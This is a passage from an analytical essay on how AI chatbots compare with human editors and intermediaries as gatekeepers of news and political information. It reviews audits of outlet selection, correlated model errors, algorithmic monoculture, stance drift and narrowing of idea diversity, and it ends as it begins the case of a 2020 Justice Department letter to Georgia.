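Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, describe how a chatbot with web access produces an answer about the news. Something drops out at each step:

1. **Query.** The model turns the reader's question into search terms. "What's going on in the election?" might become "election latest polls", which is unlikely to find an article about hospital waiting lists, even if waiting lists are what the parties are arguing about.
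2. **Retrieval.** A search engine returns matching pages from its index. It can't return a page it has never indexed, and it may have only the headline of an article behind a paywall.
3. **Ranking.** Software puts the pages in order, and the model works from the ones near the top. An article in fifteenth place may have no effect on the answer, whatever it reports.
4. **Summary.** The model writes a few paragraphs from those pages. Most of the facts in them disappear, and so do the headlines and wording that editors chose.

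Suppose newspapers publish 500 articles about an election in a week. If the search terms match 100 of them, the search engine returns 20 of those, and the model receives 6 of the 20, the answer can draw on just over 1 percent of the coverage. Mr. Gates, the wire editor in White's study, printed about a tenth of what he received. But he was filling a page for a whole town, while a chatbot answers one question at a time and the reader can ask another.

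Someone who sees only a chatbot's answer can't tell which step left out a story. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) addresses this by setting the search results in advance. It uses five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from the LLM Election Observatory project, with a pool of ten articles for each, most of them recently cited by real AI systems. If two models receive the same ten articles and give different answers, the difference can't come from retrieval.

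Editors have already made many decisions before any of these steps begins. If no newspaper sent a reporter to a council meeting, there may be no article about it for a search engine to find. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* notes that the information in chatbots' answers frequently comes from journalism, even though users never visit the outlet that paid for it. Editors therefore still decide which stories to commission and which to ignore, but they lose the power to put a story at the top of the page, because a chatbot typically receives articles one by one, without the layout that showed how important an editor thought each was.

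(A chatbot that doesn't search writes only from what it learned in training. Editors' choices still affect it, since its training text includes years of news, but it knows nothing about this week.)

### The Norwegian election of 2025

Stefan Geiß, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, made the most direct comparison with editors in a 2026 article in *Communication and Change*. He compared how much emphasis chatbots, search engines and news websites gave each issue, candidate and party during the 2025 parliamentary campaign. When he used conventional queries, the emphasis on issues and candidates was very similar in all three.

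The simplest explanation is that chatbots repeat what the news sites report. But the chatbots and the editors could also both have been following the parties' campaigns, the same problem that McCombs and Shaw faced in Chapel Hill. Similar emphasis also doesn't mean similar content, since a chatbot could give taxes as much attention as a newspaper does but report different facts about them, much as the Ohio editors filled similar proportions with different stories. Still, a Norwegian who switched from a news site to a chatbot and asked ordinary questions would have gotten much the same idea of what the election was about.

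News sites and chatbots differed mainly in how they divided attention among the parties. News sites concentrated on the large ones, while chatbots gave all the major parties roughly similar attention. Equal attention helps smaller parties at the expense of larger ones, even though it sounds fairer. Suppose nine parties are running and newspapers cover each in proportion to its support, so that a party with 30 percent of voters gets 30 percent of the coverage and a party with 5 percent gets 5 percent. A chatbot that treats all nine alike gives each about 11 percent, which more than doubles the small party's share and cuts the large one's by almost two-thirds. An editor may have good reasons for either policy, such as informing voters about the likely next prime minister or giving newcomers a hearing.

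The chatbots no longer resembled the news sites when queries included personal information, such as the user's occupation or ideology. The issues and parties they emphasised then shifted significantly depending on the query. Geiß warns that users and chatbots could together start a spiral in which people see more and more of what suits their own side. A small voter survey that accompanied the study suggests this was not yet happening much, because few people used chatbots and most who did asked conventional questions.

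Norwegian editors had planned to offer election chatbots of their own. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of their newsrooms during the same campaign, reports that the AI manager of the newspaper VG had said he would be surprised if VG didn't have one. Tests then showed that readers had little interest in them, and the newsrooms used generative AI far less than they had intended.

### Which outlets the reader sees

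Minici and colleagues studied whose articles chatbots show readers. On seven evenings in May 2025, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, from the war in Gaza to sea-level rise, and compared the links with those from Google News. All three companies have since released several newer generations of models, so the exact results are out of date, but the method is still useful.

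| System | Links returned | Different outlets, all topics | Different outlets per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 |

GPT-4o-Mini returned almost as many links as Google News but took them from fewer than half as many outlets. Each outlet appeared 13 times on average, compared with about 6 times in Google News. Gemini's total number of outlets understates its range because it often gave fewer than the ten links requested. Per topic, the difference between Gemini and Google News in number of outlets was not statistically significant (p = 0.093), but the other two models used significantly fewer outlets than Google News.

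The study also measured how evenly each system spread its links among outlets, using the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The index is 0 if every outlet appears equally often and approaches 1 as the links concentrate on a single outlet. For example, if three outlets share ten links, the index is 0.07 for a split of 4, 3 and 3, and 0.47 for a split of 8, 1 and 1. The paper's abstract states that the models in general spread attention less evenly than Google News, but the difference was significant only for GPT-4o-Mini.

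The three models linked to fewer outlets, but all linked to more reliable ones than Google News did when Minici and colleagues rated reliability with a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain. With ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, GPT-4o-Mini did better than Google News, Gemini about the same and Claude slightly worse. Claude also linked more often to official bodies and campaign groups, including the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Human Rights Watch. A reader who follows such a link bypasses editors, but a press office has still selected what appears on the page.

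By the same website's ratings, Claude and GPT-4o-Mini favoured outlets further to the right than Google News did, and Gemini favoured outlets slightly further to the left. But earlier audits that the paper cites found that Google relies on a small set of outlets and leans left, so a system to the right of Google News may be nearer the centre.

A more troubling result is that GPT-4o-Mini ranked OpenAI's commercial partners higher than the other systems did and gave them a larger share of its links. The researchers identified 68 such outlets from public documentation. OpenAI may not have intended this, since a partnership may simply make an outlet's articles easier for the model to retrieve. Not every partner benefited. The Guardian's owner announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, yet the Guardian was one of two newspapers, along with the *New York Times*, to which the models generally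 gave less prominence than Google News did. An outside audit can't settle whether OpenAI favours its partners, and readers are even less able to tell.

Telling the models about the reader made no significant difference. Minici and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of rich or poor, male or female, old or young, and left-wing or right-wing. They fixed the topic, so a model could change only the outlets, whereas in the Norwegian study, which appears to contradict this result, a personal detail could change the subject itself. A nurse who mentions her job may therefore hear more about hospitals, but from much the same outlets as everyone else. Repeating a query to GPT-4o-Mini also gave fairly stable results. The typical overlap between two sets of links was 0.8, roughly what two lists of ten would score if they shared nine.

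The audit mostly shows what happens when one company's program replaces another's, so it doesn't directly compare machines with editors. Google News is also software, and it chooses among outlets, whereas an editor chooses stories only for their own paper. Google makes both Google News and Gemini, which may be why Gemini resembled Google News more closely than the other two models did on several measures. The comparison with editors is also limited because the prompt told the models to return titles and links with no commentary, which tested retrieval and ranking but not summaries.

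### The elections of 2024

An older audit provides further evidence that chatbots inherit their selection from search engines. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, used automated browsers to put neutral questions, such as "Who should I vote for", to four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo) and two AI systems before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. The AI systems were Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which could not. Almost all of the roughly 4,360 queries went to the search engines. Only 205 answers came from the AI systems, 128 about the European election and 77 about the American one.

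In the United States, the researchers asked search engines and Copilot which issues mattered most. They used surveys to classify each issue in the results as mattering more to Republican or Democratic voters. In Google's results, 83 percent of the issues mattered more to Republicans. Excluding the economy, which is important to nearly everyone, the share was 62 percent. The other search engines were more balanced. Copilot's mix of issues closely resembled that of Bing, which Microsoft also runs, so Copilot's emphasis probably came from the retrieval step.

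In the European election, all four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. The search engines mentioned it more than polls, past results or media coverage would predict. The AI systems' answers were more balanced, though they still gave extra prominence to the far right and the Greens. If the comparison with media coverage is sound, search engines already had agenda power of their own and were not just passing on editors' priorities.

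The AI systems also refused to answer some questions, which is a form of blocking power. But a user can see a refusal and look elsewhere, whereas a reader of Mr. Gates's front page couldn't tell from the page alone which stories he had rejected.

### AI inside the newsroom

AI also affects which stories editors publish. For *Rationalisation of the news*, Simon (2025) interviewed 143 people at 34 leading publishers in the United States, Britain and Germany and found that the publishers used AI at every stage, from finding stories to recommending them. One American organisation trained a model to find laws hidden inside congressional bills. It worked well enough that journalists had to start a new line of reporting to cover what it found. At another organisation, a model suggested leads over a long period, but journalists ignored them or switched the model off when they were busy.

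Simon largely agrees with the view that AI systems are only new tools for old purposes. But he also argues that control shifts, at least partly, from journalists to these systems, and through them to technology companies and the people who run news organisations. The technology companies own the models and much of the computing infrastructure, and they set the terms of use. They also control search and social services that bring readers to the news, so they can gain both from supplying the AI and from directing readers to the news.

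Story recommendations illustrate the argument about managers most clearly. Interviewees claimed that AI recommendations produced click-through rates 10 to 30 percent better than human editors' choices, though Simon couldn't verify this. A manager with such a figure can ask an editor why a worthy but unpopular story should keep its place. At one publisher, analysts tell the editors when a story in second position is doing badly. The editors may answer that it doesn't matter, and they keep real authority over the page as long as they can do so.

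The interviews only partly support this claim. They show that publishers depend on suppliers and that data now enters editorial discussions. They can't show how many stories gained or lost prominence as a result, and Simon does not claim to measure this. He interviewed 121 of the 143 people before the end of 2022, when few newsrooms used language models, and he left out local and regional papers. Many interviewees said that they still relied mainly on human judgement. Simon suggests that they may not notice, or may not disclose, how far recommendation software has come to influence that judgement, which is possible but hard to test with interviews.

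AI can affect the news before a newspaper editor sees it. According to Reuters Institute's *Norway*, the Norwegian news agency NTB used an AI-generated summary full of errors as the basis for a published report about a threat to telecom security. Newspapers take agency copy partly to avoid having to check everything themselves, so an error like this can easily reach their readers.

### What editors had already lost

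The case for continuity is that editors had lost much of their control over what people see before chatbots arrived. The Reuters Institute reports that in 2026, for the first time, more people across the surveyed countries got news from social media and video networks (54 percent) than from television (52 percent) or from news organisations' own websites and apps (51 percent). Since 2020, the share using television for news has fallen by 13 percentage points and the share using news sites by 12. Social media and video networks are now the main source for 30 percent of people, up from 22 percent five years ago. Chatbots are the main source for 1 percent, so they can hardly have caused this shift.

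Editors still decided what to publish, but platforms took over deciding which article reached which reader, through feeds and search rankings. Simon points out that such systems often rank news by engagement and users' preferences instead of journalistic standards. They also influence editors, because newsrooms watch which topics are trending and write headlines to suit search engines. A change at a platform can have large effects on publishers. In March 2026 the chief executive of Reach, a British publisher, told investors that visits from Google Discover, a personalised feed on phones, had fallen by 46 percent in half a year as Google gave more room to video and users' own posts.

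However, some of the recent losses may come from AI. Visits from Google searches to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, while Google was adding AI summaries to its results. Many in the industry blame the summaries, but Google mostly doesn't show them for breaking news, so how much of the fall they caused is uncertain.

The continuity argument is stronger for the choice of stories and outlets than for the choice of facts and words. When a search engine or a social network sent a reader to an article, the reader got the editor's version, including the headline and the order of paragraphs. A chatbot rewrites the article and may leave out a paragraph near the end that complicated the story.

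### What moved and what is new

On ordinary questions, most of the evidence suggests that chatbots have either taken over power that others held or taken none. If a Norwegian chatbot emphasises the same issues as the news sites because it relies on them, the editors still largely set the agenda. Where chatbots choose different outlets than Google News does, they take over power from an aggregator, not from an editor. Their more even attention to parties replaces the editors' policy with another one, but this changes the direction of the influence and doesn't by itself show that a chatbot has more of it.

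The summary is a more likely source of added power. With a page of search results, readers chose which headlines to open and which articles to finish. A chatbot that merges six articles into three paragraphs makes those choices for them and also takes over the wording from editors. How much power this adds depends on how often people still open the sources, and the evidence on that conflicts. According to the Reuters Institute, 42 percent of people who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through to the original, compared with 44 percent for search and 36 percent for social media. But people may overstate how often they click, and the three groups of users differ. Minici and colleagues cite July 2025 research by the Pew Research Center, which found that Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared.

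Chatbots also do things that newspapers never did for individual readers. Among people who get news from chatbots, 42 percent ask follow-up questions, the most common use, and a third ask whether a news source is reliable. Judging reliability gives a chatbot some influence over which editors people believe. No editor had that power over competitors, though media critics and fact-checkers had a little of it. These assessments may well be useful to readers, especially where the press is not free. The Reuters Institute found that asking for them ranks highly among uses in Hong Kong and Turkey.

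The other clear source of added power is personal questions, such as whom to vote for. A newspaper might endorse a party, but it gave every reader the same endorsement. Digital Watch's *Dutch watchdog warns AI chatbots threaten election integrity* reports that in over half of the Dutch data protection authority's tests, chatbots recommended one of the same two parties, Geert Wilders's Freedom Party or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, often regardless of what the user had said they wanted. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen reported in 2026 that ChatGPT and Gemini also tend to favour certain parties when users ask whom to vote for. The even treatment of parties in Norway doesn't carry over to every kind of question, because a chatbot can describe all the parties at similar length and still favour some of them in its voting advice.

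For now, the people most exposed to this added power are also better placed than most to resist it. Chatbot users are more likely than others to be heavy news readers who consult several outlets, and 38 percent of them belong to the survey's most intensive group, compared with 22 percent of all respondents. They are also more likely to trust news from chatbots, with 44 percent doing so compared with 17 percent of non-users. Heavy readers who trust a chatbot may still notice when it leaves out the morning's main story, because they have already seen it elsewhere, but the 1 percent who rely mainly on AI are less likely to notice.

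## Scale and consistency across many interactions

A missing story matters more when millions of people miss it at once. If a newspaper editor drops a story, that paper's readers don't see it, but a chatbot can leave it out of every answer it gives that morning. This effect combines scale, which is the number of decisions one gatekeeper affects, with consistency, which is how reliably the gatekeeper leans the same way.

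Scale and consistency can exist without each other. A program that chose headlines at random for a billion people would have scale but no consistency, so it would help each party about as often as it harmed that party. A town newspaper editor who buries every press release from the Greens is consistent but affects only that town.

### Reach and tailoring

| Gatekeeper | Reach | Tailoring to the individual |
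|---|---|---|
| A congressional aide | One member | Close, because the aide knows the member's views and habits |
| A wire service | Many newsrooms and, through them, their readers | None, because every newsroom gets the same text |
| A search engine | Much of the online public | Some, because results depend on the search terms and sometimes on the user |
| A chatbot with over a billion weekly users | A large share of the online public | Close, because it writes a new answer to each question |

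Human gatekeepers mostly had to choose between reach and tailoring. An aide who serves one member can fit a memo to that member, while a wire service reaches readers everywhere because it writes each story once. A chatbot can reach many people and tailor its answers to each of them, which makes its leanings harder to notice. Anyone could have compared Mr. Gates's front page with another town's and seen that Cardinal Stritch's complaint was missing. Two chatbot users who compare answers will find differences even if the chatbot has no leaning, so they can't easily tell whether a difference reflects a leaning or chance.

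A chatbot's weekly user count overstates its agenda power, since many users want a recipe or help with homework. But even if only one user in a thousand asks about a coming election, a chatbot with a billion users gives a million answers that might affect a vote, while Mr. Gates's newspaper had a circulation of about 30,000.

### Small tilts and large ones

Let a gatekeeper's tilt be the number of percentage points by which it shifts one party's lead over another among its audience. Suppose 10,000 editors have audiences of equal size, and each editor's tilt is drawn independently from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The tilts mostly cancel, so their average is typically about 5/√10,000 = 0.05 points from zero.

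If one AI system with a tilt of 1 point replaced the editors, each reader would get a less slanted picture than most editors provided, but the slant would be the same for every reader. The average tilt would therefore be 1 point, about 20 times the previous average.

Whether this is better or worse depends on what people are deciding. Suppose each editor's town elects a mayor from one of the same two parties, and that without any gatekeeper the leads would be spread evenly from 20 points for one party to 20 points for the other. If the editors' tilts follow a bell curve, they change the winner in about 1,000 towns. Roughly half of these changes favour each party, so one party typically has a net gain of only about 30 mayors. The AI system changes the winner in only 250 towns, but all 250 changes favour the same party. Under the AI system, each town is therefore more likely to elect the mayor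 it would have chosen without a gatekeeper, but the national result shifts further toward one party.

The difference in the national total disappears if the editors share a tilt of 1 point on top of their personal ones, because their average is then also about 1 point. Real intermediaries often do lean the same way, as congressional aides of both parties did when they underestimated support for background checks. Shared consultants and copied bills were also spreading the same advice across many campaigns and legislatures before language models existed.

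The contrast is also weaker when audiences are unequal. If one national editor had 10 percent of all readers and the other 9,999 divided the rest, the average tilt would typically be about 0.5 points instead of 0.05, because the smaller editors' tilts would not cancel the largest editor's. An AI system therefore increases the average tilt most where many small gatekeepers used to disagree, and much less where a few large ones already dominated.

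### Counting independent advisers

Advisers can also make the same mistakes on the same questions without leaning one way overall. These correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose *n* advisers are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they move together perfectly. Averaging their answers is then only as reliable as averaging this number of independent advisers:

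*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The House of Representatives has 435 members' offices. If their errors had a correlation (*r*) of 0.05, they would count as about 19 independent advisers. At 0.6, they would count as about 1.7. These values of *r* are illustrations, not estimates of how House offices behave. Adding offices would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, so even a million offices would count as fewer than two at a correlation of 0.6.

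The formula does not detect a constant bias, though. If every office overstated support for a policy by 10 points on top of unrelated random errors, the correlation would be zero and the formula would give 435 independent advisers, but their average estimate would still be 10 points too high. So a test of whether AI systems make opinion more uniform needs to measure both the correlation and the average error.

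### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If each office chose a different company's chatbot, the offices might keep some independence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both erred, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so they would have matched a third of the time by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

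*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the adviser formula to nine models from seven families. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation of their errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if they had erred independently.

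Kohli estimates that human panels were about twice as independent, equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent advisers on three sets of questions. But Kohli counts an answer as right if most of 100 people chose it. A mistake that most people share therefore counts as correct, so the human panels may be less independent than the estimate suggests.

The models in that panel date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones don't seem to err more independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The three models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and of 0.60 on a second set of questions, about safety. At these correlations, a minister who asks two such chatbots has the equivalent of about 1.3 independent advisers.

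Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small, weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority vote of this mixed group was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3 percent). Independence is useful only if the extra advisers know enough, and one well-informed adviser can be more useful than several who know little.

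An average correlation can also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 models in one pool failed together on 3.3 percent of questions, 30 times the 0.11 percent that a standard statistical model predicted from their average correlation of 0.46. An office that checks its chatbot against fourteen others would still miss these shared failures.

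Asking one model repeatedly helps even less than asking several different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough numerical estimates, the correlation between errors was 0.59 across different models and 0.91 across repeated answers from the same model. Thirty answers from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent answers, and by the same formula, thirty from one model would be equivalent to about 1.1.

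The evidence is mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers on its 62 tasks, while the weaker models averaged 0.90 with each other. A second chatbot's independence therefore depends on the task and on which chatbots are paired. All these studies also tested answers that someone could mark, but there is no answer key for what a briefing omits, so a second chatbot may catch omissions better or worse than these figures suggest.

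#### Where the shared errors come from

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison with people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. All three models also tended to overestimate the probability that an event would happen.

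But the models may have learned some of these errors from people. On questions that Metaculus resolved before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters' bias varied by topic in much the same way as the models' bias (a correlation of 0.87). With only five topics, this evidence is only suggestive. Even if part of the models' shared bias came from people, the models repeat it more uniformly than a crowd of forecasters does.

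Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch and found none. But the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also much better forecasters than these models, and less skilled people may be more willing to copy a chatbot's answer.

### A better tool can make the total worse

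Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared tool can make its users worse off once they all adopt it, even if it is more accurate than each user's own judgement.

Suppose, for example, that two firms each want to hire one person from a large pool that contains one outstanding candidate and many interchangeable ones. Each firm's recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 50 percent of the time and otherwise near the bottom, independently of the other firm's recruiter. A commercial screening tool ranks that candidate first 70 percent of the time, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

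| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the tool | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the tool whether or not its rival uses it, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35 percent chance of hiring the candidate, down from 37.5 percent when neither used it. The chance falls because at least one of two independent recruiters found the candidate 75 percent of the time, while the shared tool gives the firms only one chance, which succeeds 70 percent of the time.

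The paradox occurs only if the tool is better than the recruiters, but not by too much. In this example, a tool with an accuracy above 75 percent would leave both firms better off. If its accuracy were below about 67 percent, a firm whose rival had the tool would do better to keep its recruiter. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if ranking errors meet two conditions, the paradox always occurs at some level of accuracy. The losses in their own examples are small. In one case with three candidates, the firms lose about 4 percent of the total value, and in another with three firms, the average falls only from .552 to .551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a tool does no harm.

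*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that the damage is limited. However many firms and tools there are, firms choosing for themselves get at least half of the best total value they could have achieved. (Robert Kleinberg is not the Jon Kleinberg of the earlier paper.) The proof assumes that candidates never have negative value and that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than to reverse them. If the advice is biased towards putting worse candidates ahead of better ones, the guarantee weakens gradually as the bias grows, and it disappears only if the bias can be arbitrarily strong. In this model, a strong shared bias can therefore do more damage than ordinary inaccuracy.

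Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms using various models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, almost everyone would have gotten at least one. But this comparison exaggerates the models' effect, because human recruiters working independently would also all reject some of the same unqualified applicants.

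The same reasoning applies to offices that don't compete. Suppose 20 offices each have a 10 percent chance of noticing a harmful clause in a long bill. If they read independently, at least one will notice it 88 percent of the time. If they all rely instead on one AI summary that catches it half the time, each office is five times as likely to hear about the clause, but there is a 50 percent chance that nobody does. If the offices used the summary and also kept reading, the chance that someone notices would rise to 94 percent. So the loss comes from giving up independent reading, and it is unclear how much of it offices give up.

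### What happens to a mild opinion

A shared tool can change the strength of a message as well as leave parts of it out. In *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a language model wrote a short argument from a specified position on a debating topic, such as "We should increase fuel tax". A second copy read the argument and rated its position on a five-point scale from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". This resembles a constituent using a chatbot to write a letter and an aide using a chatbot to sort the mail. The researchers ran each of 112 topics 100 times from each starting position, for nine models.

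None of the models preserved the original position more than 70 percent of the time with ordinary prompts. GPT-5.4, the newest, did so 59 percent of the time. It preserved strong positions almost perfectly, but preserved "Agree" only 15 percent of the time and "Disagree" 14 percent. The second copy read these mild positions as their strong versions about four times in five. All nine models turned mild positions into strong ones more often than the reverse.

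An AI system that consistently exaggerates how strongly people hold their views can mislead an official without favouring either side. If 1,000 people mildly support a fuel tax and 1,000 mildly oppose it, an official who relied on the system would still see an even split, but would mistake mild disagreement for bitter conflict. The official might then leave out of the memo a compromise that most people would accept.

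Complete reversals also occurred. They made up less than 2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but were concentrated in certain topics. When asked to argue for "Agree" on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", GPT-5.4 wrote 20 arguments, each of which most human readers took as disagreement.

Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on that proposition without AI help. Individual readers matched the majority's judgement 74 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for GPT-5.4. The people were more reliable, but they still disagreed with the majority about a quarter of the time, so part of the measured drift probably reflects the vague line between "agree" and "agree strongly". The study covered one topic and had no human writers, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary chain of constituents and aides distorts opinions. Aides already misjudged their constituents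 by wide margins, and no one has tested both chains on the same letters.

### Better ideas, less variety

Proposal power depends on which options someone thinks of, and experiments have repeatedly found that AI narrows the range. The best-known experiment, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, dates from 2023 and used GPT-4, so its exact results are out of date. In it, 758 employees of the Boston Consulting Group did realistic consulting tasks, some with AI and some without. One task was to suggest new markets for a shoe company. According to VentureBeat's *Enterprise workers gain 40 percent performance boost from GPT 4*, consultants with AI produced better but less varied ideas than those without it.

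This is a good trade for a single client, who needs one good idea and doesn't care whether other firms received the same one. The loss appears when twenty shoe companies hire consultants and all enter the same market. As in the hiring example, each user can gain while the group explores fewer possibilities.

Later studies mostly support the finding. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six experiments from four studies and found that AI assistance reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, with a wide plausible range of 0.40 to 1.33. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites an extreme case in which only 6 percent of ChatGPT's ideas for a toy were unique, compared with all of the human ones. It also cites research on 52,000 chess players in which AI feedback improved their play but led them towards similar openings. *AI and Its Impact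 on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI's ideas for new products were seven times as likely as human ones to rank among the best 10 percent, but resembled each other more.

The loss of variety may be avoidable. In an earlier experiment on short stories, writers who received ideas from AI produced more similar stories. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with ideas from a varied set of AI characters, and the stories did not become significantly more alike. The new experiment had 97 stories, a third as many as the original, so it could have missed a small effect. But the result suggests that some of the sameness comes from everyone using a model's default form, which an office or a supplier could change.

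### How consistent AI systems are

The argument about scale depends on an AI system leaning the same way each time, which is only partly true. Wording can change its advice. Park's short descriptions of commercial pressure, for example, sometimes reversed GPT-5 mini's recommendations. Personal details can also change what a system says. In the Norwegian audit, chatbots emphasised different issues when a query mentioned the user's job or ideology.

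Other changes have little effect. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options for GPT-4o mini, the share of preserved positions rose only from 57.0 to 58.4 percent. Removing the randomness from the second step left it at 57.1 percent. In Kohli's panel, new wording, a reversed order of labels and more randomness each left the effective number of advisers at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it slightly, to 1.9, because their errors became more alike.

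Random variation between a chatbot's answers doesn't remove an overall tilt. If the answers scatter by 5 points around a 1-point tilt, the average of a million answers is still almost exactly 1 point off. Personalisation can remove the tilt from the total, for example if the chatbot leans left with left-wing users and right with right-wing ones. But then each user gets a slanted picture, even if they wanted their own bias corrected, and the two groups could still struggle to agree despite a national average of zero.

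Competition between companies reduces the overall tilt if their models lean in different directions. If five equally popular systems had independent tilts of typically 1 point, their average tilt would typically be about 0.45 points. If the tilts had a correlation of 0.6, it would be about 0.8 points. The tilts of five companies would cancel out less thoroughly than those of 10,000 independent editors. These estimates also assume that people divide evenly among the five systems, but House offices apparently don't, since their recorded AI spending went mostly to one product.

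However, models differ. In Liu and colleagues' test, Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, preserved "Agree" 67 percent of the time and GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5.4. An office that switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 for a good reason, such as better analysis, might start to misread mild letters without noticing. An update like this makes an AI system less consistent over time, but it affects all the system's users at once, whereas replacing one newspaper's editor leaves other newspapers unchanged.

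The premise holds for some leanings and fails for others. The tendency to strengthen mild opinions appeared in every model tested and persisted through most of the changes researchers tried. A lean towards one party or policy seems more likely to depend on the question, the user and the product, so a tilt found with one prompt shouldn't be assumed to apply across a billion users.

### Correcting a tilt once

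Consistency also has an advantage, because a stable tilt is easier to find and remove. If a chatbot's answers scatter by 5 points, measuring its tilt to within 0.1 points takes about 9,600 answers, which a program can collect quickly. Measuring each of 10,000 editors as precisely would take about 96 million answers, and most of the editors would decline to take part. In one survey of senior congressional aides, fewer than one in ten replied.

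If the developer then removes the tilt, the change reaches everyone who uses the model, whereas no training course for aides could produce a comparable change in every office on the same day. In a modest example, Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to check its work as an impartial reviewer would and gave it more computing time to reason. The share of positions it preserved rose from 59 to 78 percent, and the share of messages that became more extreme fell from 33 to 12 percent. They suggest that developers could also train models directly to preserve a speaker's position.

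This seems to be the best argument for preferring one moderately tilted system to thousands of human gatekeepers, but it is stronger for some tilts than others. A test of whether "Agree" comes back as "Agree" has a clear right answer, but there is none for how much space each party deserves. The Norwegian editors and chatbots followed different but defensible policies on that question. Someone has to choose a standard before anyone can correct the system, and a mistaken standard would reach as many people as the tilt did.

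Corrections can also have side effects. Extra reasoning made GPT-5.4 more faithful overall but reduced how often it preserved neutral positions, from 72 percent of the time to 61. Each update can change the result again, and a test of the standard model may not apply to an office whose system prompt gives the model other instructions. Anyone able to correct all of a model's answers at once could also bias them all, whereas biasing the work of 10,000 human editors would have required persuading them one at a time, and some would have refused.

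## The independent judgement of human intermediaries

Independent judgement is an intermediary's capacity to assess a principal's or employer's request and to object to it, correct it or refuse it. It makes human gatekeepers hard to direct, whether for good or bad purposes. The case for protecting it is that gatekeepers sometimes do resist requests in these ways, that this has changed outcomes, and that AI systems would do it less. If so, replacing gatekeepers with AI would remove a check on whoever gives the orders.

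This argument holds even if AI has no more agenda power than an aide had. An AI system that takes over exactly the aide's real authority still removes the check the aide provided if it carries out instructions the aide would have refused.

### The letter to Georgia

In December 2020 Jeffrey Clark, who was running two divisions of the US Justice Department, emailed its leaders a draft letter to officials in Georgia, a state President Trump had narrowly lost. According to E&E News' *Inside ex-DOJ environment chief’s Trump election maneuvering*, the letter would have told the officials that the department had "taken notice" of election irregularities. Clark also suggested sending similar letters to other states. The draft, which the Senate Judiciary Committee later published, recommended that Georgia's legislature meet in special session. When Clark sent the email, courts had already rejected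 dozens of challenges to the election, and Trump's attorney general, William Barr, had said that Joe Biden won fairly.

The letter was an attempt to use agenda power. It could not change Georgia's result, but it would have put the result back in front of the state's legislators, with the Justice Department vouching for a false account of the facts.

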